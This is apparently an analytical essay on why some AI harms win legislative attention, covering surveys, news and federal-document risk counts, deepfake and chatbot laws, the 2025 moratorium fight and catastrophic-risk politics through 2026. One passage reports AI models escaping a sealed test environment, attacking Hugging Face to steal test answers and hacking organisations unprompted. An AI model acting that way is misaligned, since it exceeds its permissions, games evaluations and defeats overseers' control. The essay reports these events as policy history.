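Agreement between the parties affects whether attention to a harm turns into law. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, and examined how three states passed laws on AI. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators they emailed (about 2 percent) took part, though they came from 44 states.

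Many answers hardly differed by party. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Seventy-three percent, including 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans, considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than easy enough to address. The parties disagreed more about what to do. Two thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight.

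With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the survey can detect a gap between the parties as large as the one over regulation but could easily miss a modest one. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably also more interested in the subject than their colleagues. The case studies are therefore a useful check on the answers.

Jacobson and colleagues argue that four things can set off a partisan dispute: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who lobbies, and which existing policy area the issue gets attached to. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican proposed a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of racial bias, and some legislators denied that such bias existed. The sponsor then argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The legislature dropped the bias requirement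 and unanimously passed a law opening the software's records to the public.

Both parties supported Illinois's 2019 law on AI in job interviews, which required employers to notify applicants and get their consent. A small group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required some employers to report the race of applicants. In Colorado, a 2021 bill about discrimination by insurers passed on a party-line vote, with insurers and business groups on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. The next year, a facial recognition bill won some Republican votes, although it temporarily stopped police and schools from buying the technology. Six academics supported that bill, whereas none had testified on the insurance bill.

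Baumgartner and Jones said that an issue's image and the venue that handles it affect its fate, and these cases support this. Jacobson and colleagues add that people promoting a new issue can sometimes choose which policy area it belongs to, which they call "subsystem shopping". But the cases differ in several ways at once, so nobody can tell whether the academics or the subject persuaded Colorado's Republicans. The cases also include only bills that became law, so they leave out disputes that killed a bill.

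This account fits deepfake laws fairly well. Most of them define the harm as abuse or deception of particular people, a problem that neither party owns, and they have usually passed by very large majorities. The DEFIANCE Act fits less well. If its supporters are right about why the House has not voted on it, a bill can become partisan because of its sponsor's name, a cause that is not among the account's four.

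## Comparing attention and money across AI risks

Two kinds of deepfake are too few to show which features of a harm attract attention. Researchers have recently sorted thousands of news stories and government documents by type of AI risk, which allows wider comparisons. Several use a list of 24 risks in seven groups, compiled by the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

### Which risks make the news

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. The study used a language model to help find 12,385 articles that described a negative effect of AI, from 105 outlets in six countries, and to help assign each effect to one of MIT's seven groups. An article could count in more than one group. The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each of four groups.

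| Risk group | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

The least covered group, at 9.3 percent of all the articles, was human-computer interaction, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots.

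These groups are too broad to settle the argument about deepfakes. "Malicious use" includes political propaganda, cyberattacks, weapons and fraud, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* places "humiliating or sexual imagery" in the same category as scams. Britain's 38 percent could therefore be mostly stories about elections, scams or fake nudes.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used narrower categories in a second study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which sorted 16,312 articles from 27 countries. About 25 percent mentioned economic risks such as job loss, and 18.5 percent mentioned deception and manipulation, especially in politics. Privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13 percent. "Content safety", which covers sexual deepfakes, child abuse material, hate speech and instructions for weapons, appeared in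 8.3 percent. Threats to human existence appeared in 7.2 percent and environmental harm in 1.9 percent.

Deception and manipulation got more than twice as much coverage as the whole category that contains sexual deepfakes, which agrees with the Swiss count. The true gap may be smaller, because some stories about sexualised images of women went into a category for legal rights. Economic risks got about three and a half times as much coverage as extinction, which contradicts the impression that extinction dominated AI news in these years.

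Small differences in these percentages mean little. The language model's labels often differed from those of human coders, so the researchers kept only the six of their twelve categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the cases that the humans had found. Even in some of those six, more than a third of the model's labels differed from the humans'. Both studies drew on the same news archive for the same period, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Because of paywalls and dead links, the researchers in the six-country study could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had identified, so free news sites are probably overrepresented.

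### The same risk in left-wing and right-wing outlets

Allaham and colleagues also compared 7,893 US articles by the outlet's political leaning. Right-leaning outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm less often than left-leaning outlets did (25.7 percent of articles versus 36.7 percent), but mentioned discrimination and toxic content more often (36.1 percent versus 24.9 percent).

The articles themselves make that second result less surprising. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about software that rejected mortgage applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Someone who only counted articles would think both sides were worried about the same problem, but a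 law that satisfied one side might do nothing for the other.

Left-wing and right-wing outlets also covered AI safety differently. Left-wing outlets tended to describe unreliable products whose safeguards were easy to break, while right-wing outlets wrote about systems that might wipe out humanity. In the 27-country study, 9.1 percent of articles in right-wing outlets mentioned existential threats, compared with 6.8 percent in left-wing outlets. Only about 6 percent of the American articles came from right-wing outlets, so the right-wing examples may come from a few newsrooms.

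Who writes about AI may matter as much as where the writing appears. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians only 14. The pieces put more stress on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, even though open letters about long-term danger were getting attention worldwide. The sample is small and covers one country, but it resembles the American pattern in which experts drove the early AI agenda.

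### Which risks appear in government documents

The US government's early documents on AI often discussed ethics but seldom mentioned anyone AI had harmed. Schiff coded 63 strategic documents, about 2,300 pages, that federal bodies published between 2016 and 2020, and 57 of them mentioned ethics. But almost 96 percent of the events and 84 percent of the statistics they cited to show why AI needed a policy concerned economic growth, military rivalry or technical progress. Forty documents cited an event related to one of these subjects, while only ten cited a protest, scandal or disaster.

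By then the press had reported on biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and sexist hiring software, but the documents mostly left these cases out. However, Schiff defines a focusing event much more broadly than Birkland does. The definition includes a computer's victory in a game and an industry's adoption of AI, which increases the share of events unrelated to social harm. One person did all the coding, and most of the documents came from executive agencies, which may use scandals less than legislators do. The finding still fits poorly with Birkland's theory, because well-known scandals seem to have had little effect on how these agencies explained the problem.

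*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent mapping and covers far more documents. It analyses 684 federal laws, bills, orders and other documents last active between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They came from AGORA, an archive kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. A language model rated whether each document ignored a risk, mentioned it briefly or described specific measures against it.

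More documents mentioned security flaws in AI systems than any other risk (332, or 49 percent). Governance failure (267), unreliable AI (261) and competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems (251) came next. No document mentioned the welfare of AI systems, and only nine mentioned risks from many AI systems interacting. The loss of value of human work and creativity appeared in 16, concentration of power in 21, and inequality and worse jobs in 36.

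For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described specific measures. The share was highest for toxic content, at 17 of 38 documents. For unsafe competition between developers, it was only 41 of 251. A count of mentions alone would therefore overstate how much the government had worked out about this risk.

Earlier mappings gave similar results. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a pilot with over 950 documents, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain*, with about 1,000, both ranked security flaws near the top and AI welfare at the bottom. They used the same archive, so we should expect them to agree. The high rank of governance failure is doubtful because MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the language model had misunderstood this category in an earlier version.

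The press and the government can differ widely in how much attention they give job loss. Economic risks appeared in a quarter of the articles in the 27-country news study, but inequality and worse jobs appeared in 5 percent of the federal documents. The two categories don't match exactly, and AGORA leaves out general laws such as those on unemployment insurance, but it is hard to explain a fivefold gap by definitions alone.

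### Official attention and expert concern

Whether the less covered risks are neglected depends on how serious they are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate the same 24 risks. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing other people's reasons. They estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table compares their estimates for the five risks they rated most severe with Hung and colleagues' counts.

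| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| Unsafe competition | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| False information | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

The experts thought concentration of power was about as dangerous as unsafe competition, but it appeared in a twelfth as many documents, and only one of those documents proposed specific measures.

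The percentages themselves are less reliable. A financial crash could pass the $100 billion threshold without killing anybody, and the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. They also rated only risks in their own areas of expertise, and specialists may overrate the importance of what they study. But when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, concentration of power came second with 23.5 percent, behind the single category of cyberattacks and weapons, so specialists' bias can't fully explain its high rating.

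Hung and colleagues suggest that officials write more about risks that fit established areas of regulation, such as privacy and security, and less about risks that are indirect, build up slowly or have no clear culprit. Stone's theory of causal stories implies the same thing, since concentration of power can't be blamed on a particular person's accident or crime. The study did not test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that the government dislikes restricting the companies whose growth it wants to encourage.

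### Where the money goes

The clearest spending figures are for institutes that study advanced AI. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. In 2024 Canada promised its own institute C$50 million over five years, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for an American one.

Private donors also pay for this research. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started a $20 million programme on safe machine learning with the US National Science Foundation in 2023. In 2025 it offered about $40 million more for technical research on AI safety. Philanthropy pays for experts and proposals that officials later use, although it is not itself policy attention.

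These sums cover different periods, so they can't be added up or read as current budgets. They do show that biological weapons and loss of control, which the institutes and donors treat as priorities, have dedicated money that job loss and wrongful welfare decisions largely lack. Sexual deepfakes fall in between. When Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, it created a new team to study criminal uses of AI, including making child sexual abuse images. Ordinary police budgets probably pay for most other public work on sexual deepfakes.

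### Seven harms compared

Comparing seven harms that differ in many ways gives a rough test of what attracts attention. For each harm, the next table lists the closest category in Hung and colleagues' data, the number of documents that mentioned it and, in brackets, the number with specific measures. It also lists the main official US response by January 2026, when the data end.

| Harm | Closest category | Main US response |
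|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Fraud and manipulation: 160 (62) | A federal crime, a duty to remove images, and laws in 46 states |
| Fraud by voice cloning | Fraud and manipulation: 160 (62) | The Federal Communications Commission's ruling on cloned voices in calls |
| Chatbots and minors | Overreliance and unsafe use: 82 (24) | Congressional hearings, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a California law |
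| Wrongful automated decisions on welfare | Unfair discrimination: 87 (37) | Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI |
| Job loss | Inequality and worse jobs: 36 (7) | Mostly studies and reporting |
| Help with biological weapons | Cyberattacks and weapons: 112 (48) | Government testing of AI models, and a California law on the most advanced AI |
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals: 38 (10) | The same California law |

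The document counts are only a rough guide, because every category is broader than the harm beside it. The paper's appendix also swaps the definitions of the fraud and weapons categories. If the language model used those swapped definitions, the two counts should be switched.

The following scores are judgements about the United States in January 2026, and another person could reasonably change several of them. A "yes" should help a harm win attention, except in the columns for a well-funded opponent and a party divide, where it should make attention harder to win.

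| Harm | Named victim | Law to extend | Organised constituency | Triggering event | Well-funded opponent | Party divide | Close to lawmakers' lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Fraud by voice cloning | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Chatbots and minors | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Welfare decisions | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
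| Job loss | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Biological weapons | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Loss of control | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |

Sexual deepfakes score "no" for a well-funded opponent because Meta, Google and Snap supported the Take It Down Act. Chatbots score "yes" for named victims because parents who blame chatbots for their children's suicides have sued the companies and testified in Congress. Voice cloning scores "partly" for a triggering event because its most famous case, the fake Biden calls, involved an election rather than fraud. Job loss scores "yes" for an organised constituency because of trade unions.

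The presence of a named victim and a triggering event best matches the pattern of policy responses. Sexual deepfakes and harm to minors from chatbots have both, and each led to new laws that mainly protect individuals. Job loss has neither, and it has produced the weakest response of the seven despite heavy news coverage. But the two predictors have identical scores in all seven rows, so the table can't show which of them matters. They may not be separate causes, since a private injury often becomes a triggering event because a victim speaks publicly.

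An organised constituency is a less reliable predictor. Unions have millions of members, far more than any group that campaigns on deepfakes, yet job loss has led to few rules. This may be because employers oppose them, or because nobody has a cheap remedy for job loss, whereas a law against posting forged nudes costs taxpayers little. Kingdon considered a workable solution important, as did Shiffman and Smith, and whether one exists might predict the results better than some of the seven columns do.

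Whether a harm is close to lawmakers' own lives adds little to the explanation. No harm is rated a clear "yes" on this factor, and two of the three rated "partly", sexual deepfakes and harm to minors from chatbots, already stand out for their victims and events. Opposition from companies is not decisive either, since California regulated chatbots for minors even though the industry had money to resist.

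Biological weapons and loss of control are the clearest exceptions to the pattern in the other rows. Neither had a known victim or a triggering event, and loss of control had no obvious law to extend, yet governments created institutes to study both, and California included them in its 2025 law on the most advanced AI. Experts, donors and security agencies seem to have brought these risks some of the attention that victims and scandals bring to other harms. Public and specialist attention may therefore have different causes and need separate lists of predictors.

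Wrongful welfare decisions are an exception in the other direction. People in the United States already have legal rights when a government cuts off their benefits, so there was law to extend, but the response has been modest. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using software that scored people's risk. Journalists helped expose the scandal, families told their stories in public, and the Dutch government resigned in January 2021. The type of harm was much the same in both countries, but the Dutch case had well-known victims and became a national scandal. Comparing one harm in two countries gives better evidence than comparing seven different harms, although Dutch and American politics also differ in many other ways.

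Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of seven predictors. A statistical model with as many predictors as cases will usually fit almost perfectly, even if none of the predictors has any influence. The scoring also depends on judgements that can easily be made to favour a theory. American actors and screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and counting them as named victims of job loss, and the strike as a triggering event, would weaken the best result in the table. Scorers who already know which harms led to laws may let that influence their scores. Attention can also produce the supposed predictors, as when news coverage helps a campaign group raise money and grow. In a fairer test, several people would score harms from records that end before any legislature has acted, then wait to see which harms led to laws.

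### The attempt to bar state laws

Congress came close to such a test in mid-2025, when senators considering the ten-year ban on state AI laws had to decide which laws to exempt. The House had already passed the ban in a budget bill. Duffy explained in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* that the ban would have prevented states from enforcing their laws on both sexual and political deepfakes.

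The bill used a procedure that restricts the Senate to budget matters, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reported that more than 260 state legislators also wrote to Congress.

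Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz that shortened the ban to five years. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* that the compromise also made exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses.

Those exceptions match the table well. Laws on sexual deepfakes and chatbots for minors had the best chance of surviving, and only these two harms have "yes" for a named victim, a triggering event and an organised constituency. The reported exceptions did not cover job loss, welfare decisions, biological weapons or loss of control. Voice-cloning fraud was a doubtful case because a cloned voice may not count as a likeness.

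One senator's interests could also explain this result. Blackburn represents Nashville's music industry, whose performers have good reason to fear imitation by AI. In the Senate she praised the states for protecting children and entertainers, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. The exceptions are therefore good evidence that an organised constituency with access to a decisive senator can protect the laws it cares about, but weaker evidence of what most senators considered important.

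The compromise collapsed during a 27-hour voting session. Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, and two other senators in proposing to remove the ban, and on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote against removal.

Senators probably felt less strongly than the 99-1 vote implies. Even Cruz, the ban's chief promoter, voted to remove it, which suggests that many senators were accepting a certain defeat. Some also had reasons unrelated to any particular harm, such as objecting to Washington overriding the states or fearing that their states would lose broadband money. The breadth of the opposition before the vote is better evidence than the margin. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement from Cantwell's side, notes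 that opponents ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress.

The result also weakens the idea that a well-funded opponent can usually stop regulation. Some prominent technology leaders had welcomed the ban, and they lost to a coalition whose most sympathetic examples were children and performers. Because the Senate removed the whole ban instead of passing the exceptions, the coalition preserved the states' power over harms it had hardly mentioned. Less than three months later, California used that power to regulate the most advanced AI, in a law that covers biological weapons and loss of control.

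## How catastrophic AI risk gained, lost and regained attention

Biological weapons and loss of control gained official attention without a known victim or a scandal. That attention rose in 2023, fell over the next year and a half, and rose again in 2026, each time for a different mix of reasons.

### Open letters and a summit

The first rise in attention began with a new capability, the chatbot ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. News coverage of AI grew about tenfold over the next six months, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). The coverage also linked AI with danger more often than before, though the study did not count stories about extinction separately.

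Well-known people then drew this interest towards catastrophic risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No major developer paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and incorporated his own AI company in the same month. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, said he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

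At the end of that month, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to make such fears easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. Top executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed it (Roll Call, 2024).

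The statement gave "another boost" to lawmakers already working on AI, according to Ponca City News' *Experts say AI poses ‘extinction’ level of risk*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said that he and his staff had met more than 100 executives, scientists and other experts. That December, he devoted one of his private forums for senators to "doomsday scenarios". ITIF's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), from a technology policy think tank, said it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found most plausible, a weakness in the case for action. Shiffman and Smith would expect such disagreement to limit the attention an issue gets.

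Governments still moved quickly. On 30 October President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests. Two days later Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could do "catastrophic" harm. A demonstration of what the technology could do, followed by warnings from people who had helped build it, was enough to bring heads of government to a meeting, even though nobody had died in an AI disaster.

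### The retreat

By June 2024, Roll Call was reporting complaints that Washington played down existential risk. No published count of articles or hearings closely tracks the decline in attention, so the best evidence for it is what officials did.

The clearest case is California's SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers of these models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm. Hinton and Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller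 ones might be just as dangerous.

Twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes, so he was not against regulating AI in general. Wilson's theory explains the difference well. A few wealthy companies would have paid for SB 1047, while everyone would have received a benefit they could not see, a smaller chance of disaster.

The change of government in January 2025 therefore sped up a decline that had already begun. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. At the next month's summit in Paris, which the French hosts called an "AI Action Summit" instead of a safety summit, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Britain's refusal is weak evidence of indifference, however, because one of its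 stated reasons was that the declaration did too little on national security.

Congress remained interested in AI itself. Its committees held four hearings on AI in one week of September 2025, including one about overriding state AI laws, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). Loss of control had also come up that June, at a House hearing with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, complained that Clark had "constantly pulled back from the brink" and stressed lesser concerns. Hilgartner and Bosk wrote about rival problems that displace one another. In this case, the rival problems, mainly competition with China and the cost of regulation, were also about AI.

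### Two narrower state laws

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to suggest a better approach. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The new law drops the shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

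New York's RAISE Act became narrower in a similar way. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after its sponsors agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts the legislature had approved. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

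Both laws passed without a disaster and while national attention was low. Kingdon's account, in which specialists revise a proposal until enough people can accept it, fits them better than any theory based on alarm. The laws became acceptable mostly because revisions reduced what they required.

### The return in 2026

Official interest returned in spring 2026, again because of a new capability. At a House subcommittee's roundtable on 16 April, members' worries ranged from leaks of government data to AI-made pornography, and the discussion "took a turn toward the existential", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would set federal rules and override state ones. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that the hacking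 abilities of Mythos, a new Anthropic model, had persuaded her (LawAI).

The draft Great American AI Act came out in early June. In the same week, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI and OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Less than three months earlier, the White House had told Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the change a "pivot". The same president was in office throughout, so a change of government can't explain it.

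In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nobody had told them to do any of this. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had hacked into three organisations, starting as early as April. The damage was limited, but one advocacy group called the attack a "warning shot", and it came close to being a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

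Obernolte and Trahan soon introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Two other representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, one of the duties Newsom had rejected in 2024.

On 28 July, 1,171 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the letter carried more authority than one from junior staff alone.

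Public attention peaked in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote in a post that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, another former employer, was acting responsibly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had received over 110 million views. Fortune (2026) compared the reaction with four earlier episodes of the same kind and found that none had drawn such a fast response from both parties. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, used the post to press for a ban on superintelligence that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed.

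Coxon's message was an old one. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent saw a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. But the circumstances had changed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, also supported Coxon and pointed to the recent hacks, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Coxon had also given up shares in Anthropic shortly before its planned stock market listing, which, according to a Fortune (2026) commentary, protected Coxon against charges of self-interest.

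According to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the companies' chief executives then kept the story in the news by calling for a slowdown. All this happened within two months, so nobody can say how much of the response the hacks alone would have caused. But earlier resignations without a recent incident had much less effect, and the hacks did not reach as large an audience until there was a person to tell the story.

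OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, used Kingdon's term when he wrote of several bills in Congress, "The AI policy window is open, for now." *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that people close to the negotiations thought only one of them could pass before 2027, the bill by Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader John Thune.

The White House acted first, with a voluntary accord. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page document, which promises "four layers of controls and auditing". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. At the same meeting he backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times,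 *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

### Public concern and Downs's cycle

Public concern about AI has been much steadier than official interest. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, then was 51, 50 and 52 percent over the next three years (Pew Research Center, 2026). The question is about AI in general, so the answers could miss changes in the fear of catastrophe. But YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race grew during 2025, when the federal government was showing the least interest in that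 risk.

But few people treated the danger as a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026) points out in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely.

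Polls taken after Coxon's resignation reported higher percentages. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared in mid-September, and two weeks later the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These numbers don't show a jump from 27 percent, because people can be somewhat concerned about a possibility without thinking it likely. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives had hardly changed since March. More respondents feared people who use AI to do harm (52 percent) than AI agents acting on their own (33 percent).

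Average concern has held steady, but the political divide has grown. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). Republican officials who changed their position in 2026 were therefore not following rising fear among conservative voters.

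Downs's issue-attention cycle describes how officials treated catastrophic AI risk from 2023 to 2025 fairly well. They discovered the problem with alarm, showed confidence at Bletchley that they could manage it, learned from SB 1047 what sacrifices rules would require, and moved on before anyone had solved it. But Downs thought the public would get bored or discouraged, and the polls show no such decline.

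The theory fits the second rise less well. Downs allowed for occasional revivals of interest in an old problem, and he was right that agencies created during a surge of attention tend to survive it. America's AI safety institute lost the word "safety" from its name in 2025 but continued to test models, and the June 2026 draft bill would have expanded it. But the theory doesn't explain why a revival would be larger than the original surge. Downs mostly had in mind problems such as poverty and pollution, which stay much the same or improve while attention comes and goes. AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and each advance gave officials a new reason for alarm. The theory was also meant for problems that hurt a minority more than everyone else, whereas extinction would affect everyone.

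### Who put the issue on the agenda

There are two competing explanations for how human extinction became a political subject. One is that rich donors or the AI companies promoted the subject for their own ends. In November 2025, Sacks accused the donors, saying that money from Open Philanthropy had bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI (Fortune (2025)). His evidence included polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought that AI did more good than harm. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had also questioned who was behind some of the company's critics. Safety groups called the accusations an attempt to intimidate them (Zeff (2025), *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*).

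Critics of the industry blame the companies instead. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that executives began talking about the end of civilisation just when politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and when the EU's AI Act threatened their business. It notes that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 kept to one. Talk of danger can also help a company raise money, because it suggests that only a few firms can build AI safely (Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026)). The companies also had access to lawmakers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

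Donors clearly also played a role. Open Philanthropy has funded the Center for AI Safety and, as Politico reported in October 2023, fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices. Kingdon would call the people it funded policy entrepreneurs.

But donors can't explain the timing, because they were as active in 2024 and 2025, when attention fell, as in 2023. The gap between China and the United States can also be explained without a campaign. In the international survey behind those figures, Canadians and the Dutch were about as doubtful of AI as Americans were, even though American safety groups mostly lobby Washington. Existential risk is also a poor choice for anyone trying to stir up the public. It was the least effective theme in every demographic group when the Centre for Future Generations tested messages on 1,063 people.

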